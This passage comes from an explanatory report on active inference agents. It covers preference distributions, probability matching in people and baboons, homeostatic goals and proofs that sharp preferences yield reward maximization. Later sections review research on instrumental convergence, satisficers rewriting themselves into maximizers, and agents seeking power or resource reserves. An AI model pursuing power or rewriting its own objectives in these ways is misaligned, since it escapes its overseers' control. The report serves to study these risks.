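| Toss the coin once and keep to the result | 0 | 0.357 or 1.204 |

The fixed timetable produces exactly the right shares, but day by day it scores worse than always staying at A, because the agent knows where it will be on every date and will spend some of those dates at B. The single coin toss matches the preferred distribution perfectly day by day, since on the first morning every future day has a 70% chance of being at A, but the agent will then spend its whole life in one place.

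Expected free energy is normally a sum of separate terms for each time step, as Kiefer (2025) explains in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*. Under this sum, an animal that has to divide its day between feeding and resting would get no credit for a sensible routine unless the designer included the time since its last meal or rest in the states it has preferences about.

Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, train an agent to minimize the KL divergence from a target distribution of the states it visits during an episode, averaged over many episodes. As episodes get longer, this average distribution approaches the policy's long-run distribution. The agent in effect receives a reward of ln(target probability) − ln(visit frequency) in each state, which is positive if it has visited the state less often than the target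 specifies and negative if it has visited more often.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can't solve this problem directly, because the reward changes as the agent's behaviour does. For any fixed reward there is a best policy that involves no randomness, and an agent that keeps learning such policies will keep heading for whichever state it has visited too little. Lee and colleagues saw this in a simulated grid of hallways, where the agent alternated between the left and right halves. They fixed it by keeping the policies from all stages of training and picking one at random at the start of each episode. The average over episodes can then match the target even if no single episode does.

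Another test of the method used a three-fingered robot hand that turns a knob, with a target distribution that was uniform over all angles. The hand turned the knob further in both directions with this method than with a standard one that rewards random actions. Random movements are a poor way to reach every angle, so spreading out actions doesn't necessarily spread out states.

Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, cite state marginal matching when they contrast active inference with reward maximization. They write that a maximizer tries to spend all its time in the most rewarding state, whereas an agent consistent with a preference distribution C spends time in states in proportion to how probable their outcomes are under C. The second description fits Lee and colleagues' agents well, but that behavior doesn't follow from minimizing expected free energy, since an agent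 that takes the best of several predictable plans will stay at A.

### Matching in people and baboons

People sometimes divide their choices in a way that resembles sampling at γ = 1. In *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022) had adults choose repeatedly between two shapes for small amounts of money. One shape was correct 70% of the time and the other 30%. Someone who always picked the better shape would be right 70% of the time, while someone who picked each shape as often as it was correct would be right 58% of the time.

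In the last 60 of 240 trials with two shapes, five of the 20 participants maximized, six fell between matching and maximizing, and nine matched or chose at random. In another group, which had three shapes that were correct 70%, 15% and 15% of the time, 12 of 20 maximized and only one matched. Results were similar for new participants given twice as many trials, with 13 of 39 maximizing with two shapes and 26 of 39 with three. Guinea baboons, rewarded with wheat pellets, all ended up maximizing in both versions.

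Psychologists disagree about why people match. Some think matching is an intuitive mistake, and people who make it can often recognize the better strategy when they hear it described. Others think people match because they are looking for a pattern. That would be worthwhile in most of life, where sequences are rarely random and probabilities change, and people who match are more accurate when a real pattern is present. Saldana and colleagues favour this second account, because a pattern in three shapes is harder to look for and people seem to give up sooner. But it doesn't explain every case, since people also match when they see and predict only totals, which leaves no sequence to search.

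Matching is also a good strategy for some problems. *Matching provides efficient decisions* examines how to divide effort among options with diminishing returns, and finds that dividing it in proportion to the options' worth earns about 90% of the maximum after a single evaluation of each. The shapes task has no diminishing returns, since the hundredth choice of the better shape is worth as much as the first.

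Millidge and colleagues explain matching as divergence minimization. Their explanation could hold even if people want to be right nearly all the time, provided they choose by sampling. For example, a sampling agent that prefers to be right 98% of the time would pick the better of two shapes 70% of the time if γ were about 0.54.

The three-shape task tests this explanation. At the same γ, the agent would pick the best of the three shapes only 64% of the time, because the extra option takes some of the probability. People instead picked the best shape more often. They might infer a higher γ when there are three shapes, but a defender of this explanation would need to show why, whereas the pattern-search account already explains the result. The match between people's choices and the reward probabilities is therefore weak evidence that they are matching a preference distribution.

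### Simulations

In an early comparison of active inference with reinforcement learning, Sajid and colleagues used a nine-square version of FrozenLake, a standard test in which an agent crosses a frozen lake. The agent scored 100 for reaching a frisbee and 0 for falling into a hole. It knew the two squares where these could be, but not at first which square held the frisbee and which the hole. Its preferences made the frisbee about 3,000 (e⁸) times as probable as the hole.

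Over 200 runs of 500 episodes, the active inference agent reached the frisbee in 99.88% of episodes on average. When the frisbee and the hole swapped places five times during a run, it averaged 98.90%. Its few failures seem to come from not knowing where the frisbee was, rather than from trying to visit the hole occasionally. An agent that guessed in the first episode and failed once after each swap would fail in 5.5 of 500 episodes on average, a success rate of exactly 98.90%. A version with no preferences between outcomes reached the frisbee about half the time.

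In another test, Sajid and colleagues varied the rewards and converted them into preferences. The active inference agent and a Bayesian reinforcement learner behaved almost identically. With a reward for the frisbee and a penalty for the hole, they scored 99.52 and 99.77, each in about three moves. With only the penalty, both avoided the two uncertain squares until time ran out. These preferences were so lopsided that matching and maximizing would produce nearly the same behavior, so we can't infer much from this experiment about less lopsided ones.

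Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, come closer to a test by using flat preferences and varying plan precision. Their agents live on a grid of 25 squares, with food sources in two opposite corners. Every step uses one unit of energy, a meal provides 15, and an agent that runs out dies. Food comes and goes at random, and the agent must stand on a source to find out whether it has any. The preference distribution, C, is uniform over all combinations of position and energy, except that it gives low probability to having no energy. If the agent matched C over its lifetime, it would spread its visits over the grid as evenly as survival allowed.

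The agents spread out only when their choices were noisy. At a precision of 0.5, the entropy of the squares they visited was 2.7, out of a possible 3.2, and they survived an average of 539 steps. At a precision of 10, the entropy was 0.7 and they survived 4,883 steps, spending 99.8% of their time at a single food source. Half the agents reached both sources at a precision of 1.6, but only 5% did at 2.5. The spread at low precision isn't good evidence that they were reproducing their preferred distribution, since random steps would scatter an agent over a small grid whatever it preferred.

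An agent with flat preferences still settles at the food source because it gets clear observations there, which reduce ambiguity, and can avoid starving. G therefore has a peak at the food source that C lacks, and a precise agent chooses the food source.

The results also depend on how heavily the agent penalizes death. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set the penalty for dying at 100, although the stated preference of one in a million implies a penalty of about 1,382. They chose the lower figure because it produced agents that survived and explored. With the higher penalty, agents lived much longer but used even less of the grid.

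The comparison agent follows the maximum occupancy principle. It has no preference distribution and seeks the greatest variety of future paths, which in these simulations meant maximizing the entropy of its actions over its whole future. It also avoids death, because death ends all variety. At a precision of 0.8, the active inference agent lived about as long as the comparison agent and acted about as randomly, but it made only 3.8 trips between the food sources per thousand steps, compared with 13.3. It also spent 41% of its time standing on food, compared with 26% for the comparison agent.

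The maximum occupancy agent plans ahead for variety, because its score counts the choices it will have later. The active inference agent's score does not reward it for choosing at random. It works out which action is best and then departs from it at random, so its movement is mostly random variation around a favourite place.

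## Does a preferred range make the agent stop once its needs are met?

Homeostasis, the regulation of internal conditions such as body temperature, is the strongest case for calling an active inference agent a satisficer. A body can be too warm as well as too cold, so a goal about temperature has a stopping point that a goal about money seems to lack.

### A preferred temperature

Suppose the preference distribution C is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 37°C and a standard deviation of 0.5°C. If the agent predicts that a plan will lead to a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the plan's risk is

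KL[Q||C] = ln(0.5/s) + (s² + (m − 37)²) / (2 × 0.5²) − ½

| Predicted mean | Predicted standard deviation | E[ln C] | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37°C | 0.5°C | −0.73 | 0 |
| 38°C | 0.5°C | −2.73 | 2.00 |
| 37°C | 1°C | −2.23 | 0.81 |
| 37°C | 0.1°C | −0.25 | 1.13 |

An average of 38°C is as bad for the agent as an average of 36°C, so it gains nothing by getting warmer than it prefers. To that extent, it resembles an animal that stops once it is warm enough.

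The last row shows that excessive control raises risk, as overshoot does. Holding the temperature to within about a tenth of a degree has a risk of 1.13, because the agent then predicts less variation than C specifies. Averaging 37.7°C with the usual spread has a risk of 0.98, so the agent prefers it, even though its temperature would then be above 38°C about 27% of the time.

An agent that maximized E[ln C] alone would always benefit from tighter control, because its score is highest when the temperature is exactly 37°C and any reduction in spread brings it closer to that. The gains shrink but never become losses. Cutting the standard deviation from 0.5°C to 0.1°C adds 0.48 to the score, and eliminating the rest adds only 0.02. The other agent has a stopping point because risk also includes an entropy term.

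The difference matters only if the agent can choose between plans with different spreads. Otherwise both agents choose the plan whose mean is closest to 37°C.

### Why C can't favour more without end

Wealth has no obvious optimum, unlike temperature, but an agent with a preference distribution over wealth will still regard some fortunes as too large. Probabilities add up to 1, so only finitely many amounts of money can have a probability above any fixed level above zero. C must therefore eventually fall towards zero as wealth grows, and ln C then falls without limit.

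Expected utility theory allows somebody always to prefer more wealth, but a preference distribution over unbounded wealth does not, because its probabilities must sum to one. The recipe C ∝ exp(β × reward) therefore fails for any reward that never decreases as wealth grows without bound, even one that levels off, such as 1 − 1/wealth, since the sum it divides by is infinite.

But the limit is weaker than it looks. It doesn't determine where C starts to fall, so a designer could put the peak at a trillion dollars. C can also fall gradually. If C is proportional to 1/wealth² above a million dollars, going from one million to ten million lowers ln C by only 4.6.

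The limit doesn't apply to a bounded scale. Suppose a game has scores from 0 to 100 and each extra point makes an outcome 1.1 times as probable under C. The probabilities can still add up to 1, and the distribution peaks at 100, so an agent choosing between guaranteed scores will take the highest one available. Market share, votes won and the probability of survival are also bounded.

Whether a preference distribution peaks at a moderate value can depend on the scale. Let w be wealth in millions of dollars, and let x = w/(w + 1), which runs from 0 to 1. A preference density of 2x is highest at x = 1, so more wealth always looks better. Converted to dollars, the same distribution peaks at half a million. The KL divergence is the same on both scales, even though the peak moves. If all plans leave the same small uncertainty in dollars, the agent aims for half a million. If they leave the same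 small uncertainty in x, it aims for the top of the scale. A peak at a moderate value is therefore weak evidence that an agent is moderate.

The limit also applies only to what C covers. An agent with preferences only about its temperature has no preferred amount of fuel, land or money, so it could accumulate any of them without raising its risk.

### Preferences with a flat top

The bell curve has a single best temperature. A C with a flat top, like the one that made the mild and warm rooms equally probable, is closer to Simon's two categories. Suppose C gives each of a thermometer's ten acceptable readings a probability of 9.99%, and gives the remaining 0.1% to a single outcome, "out of range".

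| Prediction | E[ln C] | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| The same acceptable reading for certain | −2.304 | 2.304 |
| Even spread over the range, never outside | −2.304 | 0.001 |
| Even spread, 0.1% chance of being outside | −2.308 | 0 |
| Even spread, 1% chance of being outside | −2.350 | 0.014 |
| Even spread, 5% chance of being outside | −2.534 | 0.148 |

An agent that maximizes E[ln C] is indifferent between the first two predictions, since every outcome in both is acceptable. It doesn't stop once it expects to be in range, because it will always take a plan that makes leaving the range less likely.

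The risk minimizer also works to reduce the chance of leaving the range until that chance reaches 0.1%. But it isn't indifferent between the first two predictions. Unlike Simon's chooser, it would accept up to about a 43% chance of leaving the range, with an even spread over the acceptable readings the rest of the time, rather than be sure of a single reading.

A flat-topped C makes the agent indifferent between the ten readings only when each option's outcome is certain, because all ten then have the same risk. When the agent can also choose how spread out its predictions are, it again prefers one option over the others.

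### Bounded goals and unbounded effort

Some researchers expect the bounded goals of active inference to make it safe. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) calls the theory a recipe for safe algorithmic decision-making. It argues that expected free energy leads to risk-averse decisions, which would matter in robot-assisted surgery, for example.

Risk aversion can also keep an agent from stopping once its needs are met. An agent that wants only to stay at 37°C has a use for fuel, a reserve in case the supply fails, and a lock on the reserve. Security, resources and control over other agents all raise its chance of staying in range, and it is hard to name a point at which they can't raise it slightly further. Writers on AI risk call this instrumental convergence, meaning that some things are useful for many different final goals.

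In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2011) argued that a satisficer may have reason to turn itself into a maximizer. His example is an agent that wants the expected number of paperclips to be at least nine and can rewrite itself. A paperclip maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected number of paperclips, so it produces at least as many on average as a satisficer would. Becoming a maximizer is therefore a simple way for the agent to reach its target, and may be easier than working out a complicated strategy in advance. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless very good rules prevent them from becoming maximizers.

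A reader of the essay gave an example in which a satisficer has to rewrite itself as a maximizer to meet its target. A game show begins with a coin toss, and the loser gets eight paperclips. The winner is offered nine, and can refuse them to get ten. A satisficer with a target of nine knows that it would accept the nine, so before the toss it expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5 paperclips. If it becomes a maximizer before the toss, it expects (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets its target.

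Other readers objected that this satisficer has no upper limit on what it values, only on how hard it tries. It would be content with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is ten. If the agent instead gets a utility of 1 for having nine or ten paperclips and 0 for any other number, a paperclip maximizer would overshoot and leave the agent with 0. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximizer, with a bounded utility function, and both sides agreed that they were now arguing about words. In the original essay, Armstrong had pointed out that an agent with bounded utility might obsessively count the paperclips it already has.

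The argument doesn't directly apply to an agent that minimizes risk. If the agent that prefers a 70/30 split between A and B handed its decisions to a maximizer of E[ln C], it would get A every time, and its risk would be 0.357 instead of 0. But it has a reason to build a more capable risk minimizer if it can't match that split well by itself.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) give a more general argument in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They call a decision-making procedure retargetable if changing one of its parameters, such as the utility function, can redirect it towards different outcomes. They prove that retargetability is enough to produce a tendency to seek power, whether or not the agent is optimal.

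Satisficers show how this can happen. Suppose one door leads to outcome X and another leads to a choice between Y and Z. Two of the three outcomes are good enough, and a satisficer picks at random between those two. If X is the bad outcome, it always takes the second door, and if Y or Z is bad, it does so half the time. Averaged over the three cases, it takes the second door 2/3 of the time, as does a maximizer whose favourite is equally likely to be any of the three outcomes.

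An agent that matches a broad preference distribution can have more reason than a maximizer to keep its options open. If it can reach a certain set of outcomes and choose its own odds among them, the lowest risk it can achieve is −ln C(set), where C(set) is the total probability that C gives to the set. New options can never increase this minimum. Suppose the three outcomes have preferences of 40%, 35% and 25%, in any order. The two outcomes behind the second door then have at least 60% between them, so the agent always takes that door, even when X is its favourite.

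But the usual active inference agent can't choose its odds, so it wouldn't get the full benefit of having both Y and Z. Being able to reach more outcomes also isn't the same as having power over other people. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but that it may not help much with prediction. We often can't tell which of two options brings more power until we know what the agent ultimately wants. Tarsney finds the claim more useful for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

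*Active Inference as a formalisation of instrumental convergence* notes that active inference doesn't fix how far ahead an agent plans, and that an artificial agent might plan indefinitely. Its total expected free energy would then be infinite, but it could keep improving by learning to plan further ahead and to carry out its plans better. The essay concludes that we can equate instrumental convergence with minimizing expected free energy.

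The essay's conclusion is plausible for an agent that always has some risk or ambiguity, but it doesn't hold for every agent. A sum of infinitely many terms can be finite, and if an agent can match C at every future time with no ambiguity, every term is zero and the agent has nothing left to improve.

Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, classifies resource acquisition as an effect of empowerment, and self-preservation as an effect of curiosity and empowerment together. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence its future observations. But Kapelko adds empowerment to the agent's objective as a separate term, so the agent's control-seeking doesn't show that an agent with only a preference distribution would also seek control.

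### When is the range safe enough?

A defender of active inference can answer that greater certainty stops lowering risk once the predicted distribution is as wide as the preferred one. For the agent with the ten acceptable readings, a huge, guarded stockpile of fuel that cut the chance of leaving the range from 0.1% to one in a billion would make the risk score very slightly worse.

How much work it takes to reach that point depends on the environment. Suppose random changes in the weather shift the agent's temperature every minute, and that before each shift the agent corrects a fixed share of its distance from 37°C. To keep the long-run standard deviation at 0.5°C, it must correct the following share:

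| Standard deviation of each minute's shift | Share of the gap to correct |
|---|---|
| 0.2°C | 8% |
| 0.4°C | 40% |
| 0.5°C | 100% |
| More than 0.5°C | No share is enough |

In mild weather the agent needs to do very little. But if the temperature shifts have a standard deviation of 1°C, correcting the whole gap every minute still leaves a risk of 0.81. The agent can then lower the risk only by changing its surroundings, for example by building a shelter. Any reduction in the shifts lowers the risk until their standard deviation falls to 0.5°C.

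Narrow preferences have the same effect as strong disturbances. If C had a standard deviation of 0.1°C, even the mild weather in the first row would be too much for the agent to correct. A designer who wants a reliable machine may well choose a narrow C, and so remove the tolerance that was supposed to make it stop.

Long horizons are a problem if leaving the range is irreversible, as it is when the agent dies. Suppose C allows a 0.1% chance of being dead at each future time. An agent planning ten minutes ahead can then accept a risk of death of about one in 10,000 per minute. If it plans 1,000 minutes ahead, it can accept only about one in a million, and if it plans a million minutes ahead, or about two years, one in a billion. The agent needs far more security as its horizon grows, even though its preference for each moment stays the same. A designer could avoid this by limiting the horizon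 or by letting C allow a higher chance of death at later times.

When an agent is already very likely to stay in its preferred range, extra security usually lowers risk only slightly. In the example with ten readings, cutting the chance of leaving the range from 1% to 0.1% lowers risk by only 0.014. An agent that draws a plan at random with a plan precision of 1 would choose the safer of two such plans 50.4% of the time. But an agent that always takes the plan with the lowest score will choose the safer one, however small the difference, even if it uses a thousand times as much fuel, because risk doesn't include fuel use unless C covers it.

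Ambiguity can also keep the agent looking for a better thermometer, much as Armstrong's agent goes on counting paperclips.

### Simulated animals

*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) models an animal that learns from rewards but wants only to stay near a set point. The animal has a drive that grows with its distance from the set point, and the reward for an outcome is how much it reduces that drive. Water is therefore rewarding while the animal is thirsty, but becomes a punishment if drinking more would overshoot the set point.

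Keramati and Gutkin prove that if the animal values sooner rewards more than later ones, maximizing its total discounted reward is equivalent to minimizing its total discounted deviation from the set point. The equivalence requires discounting. Without it, an animal that went far from the set point and came back would lose nothing, since the reward for returning would cancel the punishment for leaving.

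They also equate drive with surprise, −ln p, where p is the probability of finding the animal in a given state. In this report's notation, p is C, and the animal minimizes the average of −ln C. This is the evidence objective, with no bonus for entropy. In one simulation, the simulated animals learned to prefer the more predictable of two places that supplied the same energy on average. An ordinary reward maximizer will also stop drinking if its reward peaks at the right level of hydration, so stopping doesn't require matching a distribution.

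In another simulation, an animal started 30 units from its set point and could move one unit up or down at each step, without knowing at first which direction was better. In a million steps it never went more than 40 units from the set point. Among 100,000 such animals, followed for 1,500 steps each, the largest deviation was 61 units. These animals could not store food or change their surroundings, so the simulation didn't test whether a more capable animal would have used its spare time to prepare for shortages.

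Real animals prepare for future needs. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which animals received the same cue each day before an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared, because the animals learned to raise their temperature when the cue appeared. On the ninth day they got the cue but no ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. The simulated animals learned the same response. An animal whose current needs are met may therefore still work to meet future ones, and may even leave its preferred range to do so.

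Physiologists call this allostasis. *Allostatic Self-efficacy* describes it in active inference terms as a higher-level goal that temporarily shifts the preferred distribution, C, and so the limits it places on the agent. For example, a person's heart rate may rise before an expected fight.

*Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* (Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston, 2015) explains reflexes, habits and goal-directed behaviour with a single scheme. Seth's *Simulating interoceptive inference* describes later simulations, led by Alec Tschantz and Giovanni Pezzulo, that separate homeostatic, allostatic and goal-directed control of the body. All three kinds of control aim to reduce the gap between expected and actual bodily sensations, but they need different models of the world. Sweating requires very little foresight, while carrying water into a desert requires a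 model of where the agent will be tomorrow. An agent with a better model can therefore do much more to satisfy the same modest preference.

A homeostatic agent will regularly overshoot its set point if its designer adds even a small reward for "more". Keramati and Gutkin simulated overeating by giving tasty food a small extra reward that didn't depend on hunger. Simulated animals that began 50 units below their set point ate until they were above it and stayed there. They eventually stopped because the growing penalty for excess outweighed the reward for taste.

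### Language models with homeostatic goals

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models can pursue bounded goals over many steps. In the simplest task, the model had to keep a number near a target while random changes of between −5 and +3 were added at every step. The model chose how much to consume. Consuming raised the number and earned one point for each unit consumed. Whenever the number was more than ten from the target, the model lost ten points for each unit of deviation. The prompt explained the rules, and the model saw its full history of actions and rewards.

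Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini mostly succeeded at this. They did worse when they had to control two independent numbers, each with a target of 100. Both models sometimes raised one number far beyond its target after behaving sensibly for a while. In one run, GPT-4o mini did well for about 40 steps, then began consuming too much of the second resource and finished 227 above the target.

In the most extreme run, around step 31, GPT-4o mini started raising its consumption by five units at a time. By step 99 it was consuming 325 units, and the second number was almost 11,000 above its target. On that step it gained 325 points for consumption and lost about 110,000 for the deviation.

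That is poor evidence that the model was maximizing reward, since it could have gained far more by doing nothing. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, including that the model repeated patterns in its earlier actions, or that it defaulted to maximizing when it was uncertain. The regular steps of five fit the first explanation well. In some other runs, models settled into repetitive cycles that didn't overshoot much, which also looks more like copying earlier actions than maximizing.

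The test covered only two small models from 2024, with ten runs of 100 steps for each model and task. Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose the published runs to illustrate types of failure and don't report how often each type occurred. Newer models may do much better. Neither model was an active inference agent, so the results don't show whether minimizing risk leads to moderation. They do show that an agent may not limit its behaviour even when it is given a description of a bounded goal and rewarded correctly at every step.

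### Agents that accept any result in a range

A designer who wants something closer to Simon's idea can replace the preference distribution with a set of acceptable results. Members of the SatisfIA project, which studies agents that don't maximize, take this approach. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) give the agent an aspiration set and accept any policy whose expected total falls inside it. One example is an instruction to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for no more than €10.

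The agent plans by working out which expected totals it can reach from each situation. For a single quantity, such as profit, these form a range from lowest to highest. The agent may consider any action it likes. If that action would take the expected total too high, the agent mixes it with a counteracting one. For example, if the target is 5 and the two actions lead to expected totals of 8 and 2, the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between them. It then remembers the chosen action's total as its new target and continues in the same way. Dima and colleagues prove that the agent will meet any target that was achievable at the start.

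This agent is indifferent within the acceptable set, unlike the agent with the flat-topped C. It has no reason to prefer one point in the set to another, or to spread its predictions over the set. Dima and colleagues compare their design with active inference, where a goal can be any probability distribution, and argue that this class is too wide for formally studying many aspects of such decisions.

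However, an agent can meet a target for the average even when every possible outcome is far from it. If a person has a 50% chance of a body temperature of 27°C and a 50% chance of 47°C, the average is 37°C, but either temperature would kill them. The agent can prefer actions that reduce the variance, or the designer can set a different target. Dima and colleagues allow targets for the probabilities of particular events, so the designer could tell the agent to keep the temperature between 36°C and 38°C with a probability of at least 99%.

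Indifference also leaves open which acceptable policy the agent will follow. Dima and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the designer can use it to make the agent more cautious. One of their criteria favours actions that keep the agent out of positions from which it could make the world very unpredictable, whether deliberately or through a malfunction. Another favours staying close to a default policy, such as one learned from watching people. They recommend using these criteria to weight a random choice, because maximizing a safety criterion could have its own unintended consequences.

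They also argue that choosing at random among adequate actions is itself a safety measure, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. This is compatible with Turner and Tadepalli's result about satisficers, because their satisficers choose at random among acceptable outcomes rather than among actions. Someone who picks a random city and travels there will probably need money and a passport, whereas someone who takes random steps will probably stay in the neighbourhood.

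Dima and colleagues tested how quickly their method finds suitable policies in randomly generated environments, but not whether the resulting agents behave more safely. The choice of target probably matters as much as the method. If an agent must stay in range with a probability of 99%, many policies may be acceptable, including some that do very little. If the requirement is 99.9999%, the only acceptable policies may be those that begin by securing the fuel supply.

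## Do sharp preferences turn the agent back into a reward maximizer?

A designer can make a goal stricter by raising the required probability of success from 99% to 99.9999%. The corresponding change to a preference distribution, C, is to raise its sharpness, β, which gives more of the probability to the best outcomes. In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) prove that as β grows without limit, the agent ends up choosing a plan with the highest expected reward. Their proofs cover problems with finitely many states, actions and time steps, in which the agent already knows what its actions do and how much reward each state gives.

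### Why reward swamps entropy

If C is computed from a reward with sharpness β, then ln C(s) = βR(s) − ln Z, where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For an agent that observes states directly, expected free energy is just risk, so

G = −E[ln C] − H[Q] = −βE[R] − H[Q] + ln Z

For a plan with T steps, R is the total reward along the path, H is the entropy of the whole path, and the last term is T ln Z. That term is the same for every plan, so the agent picks the plan with the highest value of

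βE[R] + H[Q]

The entropy of a distribution over |S| states is at most ln|S|, so the entropy of a path of T steps is at most T ln|S|. The reward term has no such limit, because the designer can make β as large as they like. The core of the paper's Lemma 14 is that once β is large enough, even a small advantage in expected reward outweighs the largest possible advantage in entropy.

Suppose the agent can either have a state worth 1 for certain or toss a fair coin between two other states worth 0.8 each. The certain state scores β and the coin toss scores 0.8β + 0.693, so the coin toss scores higher only when 0.2β is less than 0.693, or β is below 3.47.

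| β | C for the best state | Risk of the sure reward | Risk of the coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 0.970 | 0.477 |
| 3.47 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 5 | 58% | 0.551 | 0.858 |
| 10 | 79% | 0.240 | 1.546 |

At the crossover, C gives the best state a probability of only one half. The agent can therefore choose exactly as a reward maximizer would while its preferences are still fairly spread out.

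Raising the plan precision, γ, doesn't turn the agent back into a reward maximizer. An agent with β = 1 and unlimited γ takes the coin toss every time, because the coin toss has the best score.

The entropy term remains however large β becomes. If two states both have a reward of 1, a plan that reaches each with probability 1/2 scores 0.693 higher than a plan that reaches one of them for certain, at every β. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, among the plans with the highest expected reward, the agent chooses those with the most entropy, whereas an ordinary maximizer would be indifferent among these plans.

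This tie-break favors entropy, which measures how unpredictable the future is. An agent can face an unpredictable future and still have few choices, so their description of the tie-break as keeping options open is generous. For example, a coin toss that locks the agent into one of two rooms gets the full bonus, even though the agent doesn't choose the room.

The lemma is about the agent's choice at each finite β, and what that choice becomes as β grows without limit. If β were actually infinite, C would give zero probability to every state except the best ones. Any plan with any chance of ending in another state would then have infinite risk, and if all plans had such a chance, the agent couldn't rank them.

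### How sharp is sharp enough?

Da Costa and colleagues state their result for the limit, but a designer has to pick a number. A short derivation, added here, shows that a finite β is enough when there are finitely many plans. Suppose the best plans beat all the others by at least δ in expected reward. A worse plan can win only if its extra entropy exceeds βδ, and its extra entropy can't exceed T ln|S|. The agent is therefore certain to choose a reward-maximizing plan if

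β > T ln|S| / δ

In the example with three states and one step, δ is 0.2, so the formula gives ln 3 / 0.2, or 5.49. The true crossover was lower, 3.47, because the coin toss had less entropy than the maximum for three states. When every plan has a certain outcome, any positive β is enough for the agent to maximize reward, as in the earlier choices between a guaranteed A and a guaranteed B.

The number of states matters little, since the formula uses its logarithm. A million states require only twice the sharpness of a thousand. The horizon can matter much more. Suppose one 100-step plan follows a fixed route and earns one extra point at the end. Another plan puts the agent in one of ten equally rewarding states at random on every step. The second plan has an entropy of 230, so the agent prefers it unless β exceeds 230. If the fixed route earned an extra point on every step, the gap would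 be 100 points, and a β just above 2.3 would be enough for the agent to prefer the fixed route.

A small gap also raises the threshold, but the agent then loses less by choosing wrongly. By the same reasoning, the plan it picks falls short of the maximum by at most T ln|S| / β, or ln|S| / β per step. With ten states and a β of 100, the bound is 0.023 points per step.

Unlike the first limit, this second one still holds when the agent can choose its own odds. With a continuous range of lotteries, some other plan is always almost as good as the best one, so δ shrinks to zero and no finite β produces exact maximization. In the three-state example with β = 10, such an agent would match C and accept a 21% chance of a state worth 0.8. This lowers its average score by only 0.043 points, so for most purposes it is a maximizer with a slight preference for varied outcomes.

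### When the agent can't see the state

Da Costa and colleagues extend the lemma to agents that see the world through a sensor (Proposition 18). Expected free energy then includes ambiguity, which also has a ceiling: with |O| possible observations, it can't exceed T ln|O|. A large enough β swamps ambiguity as well. The finite threshold gains a second term and becomes

β > (T ln|S| + T ln|O|) / δ

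Before that point, the agent will accept less reward in exchange for clearer observations. With ten possible readings and a β of 10, it would give up as much as 0.23 points of reward per step to replace a completely uninformative sensor with a perfect one. Past the threshold, ambiguity and entropy only break ties, so the agent chooses among equally rewarding plans by preferring varied states and clear observations.

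The proposition requires the agent's inferences about the current state to be exact. Most practical agents approximate them, and Da Costa and colleagues note that how well such an agent maximizes reward depends on how good the approximation is. A sharp C makes the agent choose the plan its model predicts will be most rewarding, even when the model is wrong.

### The planner also has to be good enough

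So far, a plan has been a fixed sequence of actions, but in an uncertain world the best action usually depends on what happens along the way. A rule for choosing actions is Bellman optimal if, in every state and at every time, it gets the highest possible expected reward over the remaining steps. The standard way to find such a rule is backward induction, which finds the best final action for every state the agent might be in, then works back to the present.

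Da Costa and colleagues prove that the standard active inference scheme, which scores each next action by adding up the weights of all the plans that recommend it, is Bellman optimal in the limit of large β when it looks one step ahead (Theorem 15). This guarantee does not hold over longer horizons, because the scheme also counts plans that the agent would never follow once it saw where it had ended up.

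For example, suppose an agent can stay at home, which is worth 6, or walk to a corridor with two doors. One door hides a prize worth 10 and the other hides nothing. The prize is equally likely to be behind either door, and a sign in the corridor shows which one. Anyone who can read the sign should go, because they will certainly win 10. But the standard agent compares fixed sequences of actions. Going and then taking the left door is worth 5 on average, as is going and then taking the right door, so with sharp preferences the agent stays at home.

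*Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) fixes this with a recursive scheme. The agent imagines each possible observation, works out what it would then believe and do, and adds the expected free energy of those later actions to the score of the first one. In the corridor example, it sees that it would pick the correct door whichever way the sign pointed, so it goes to read the sign. The paper notes that the scheme resembles the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state by the same kind of recursion.

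In Da Costa and colleagues' version, the agent assumes that it will take the best action at every later step. They prove that, as β grows, this version coincides with backward induction and is therefore Bellman optimal over any finite horizon (Theorem 16). It also keeps the entropy tie-break.

Such a search branches very quickly, so Friston and colleagues cut off any action or outcome whose probability falls below a threshold such as 1/16. *On efficient computation in active inference* (2023) notes that this can make the agent miss preferred observations deeper in the tree, and describes an alternative that passes preferences back from later steps to earlier ones.

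Sharp preferences could make the problem worse. With two actions, the probability of one falls below 1/16 when its score is about 2.7 lower than the other's. At β = 10, that is a difference of 0.27 points of reward. If the search judges actions by their immediate scores, the agent will not consider giving up more than that, however much it would gain later.

An agent that stays at home for 6 when it could have had 10 still compares every plan it has and picks the one it scores highest. It may look like a satisficer, but it has no threshold and didn't stop searching to save effort. If home were worth only 4, it would leave and guess at a door, and with a better planner it would go and collect the 10. Active inference researchers are trying to build better planners, and these will probably remove any moderation that comes from a weak one.

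### A sharp peak in a moderate place

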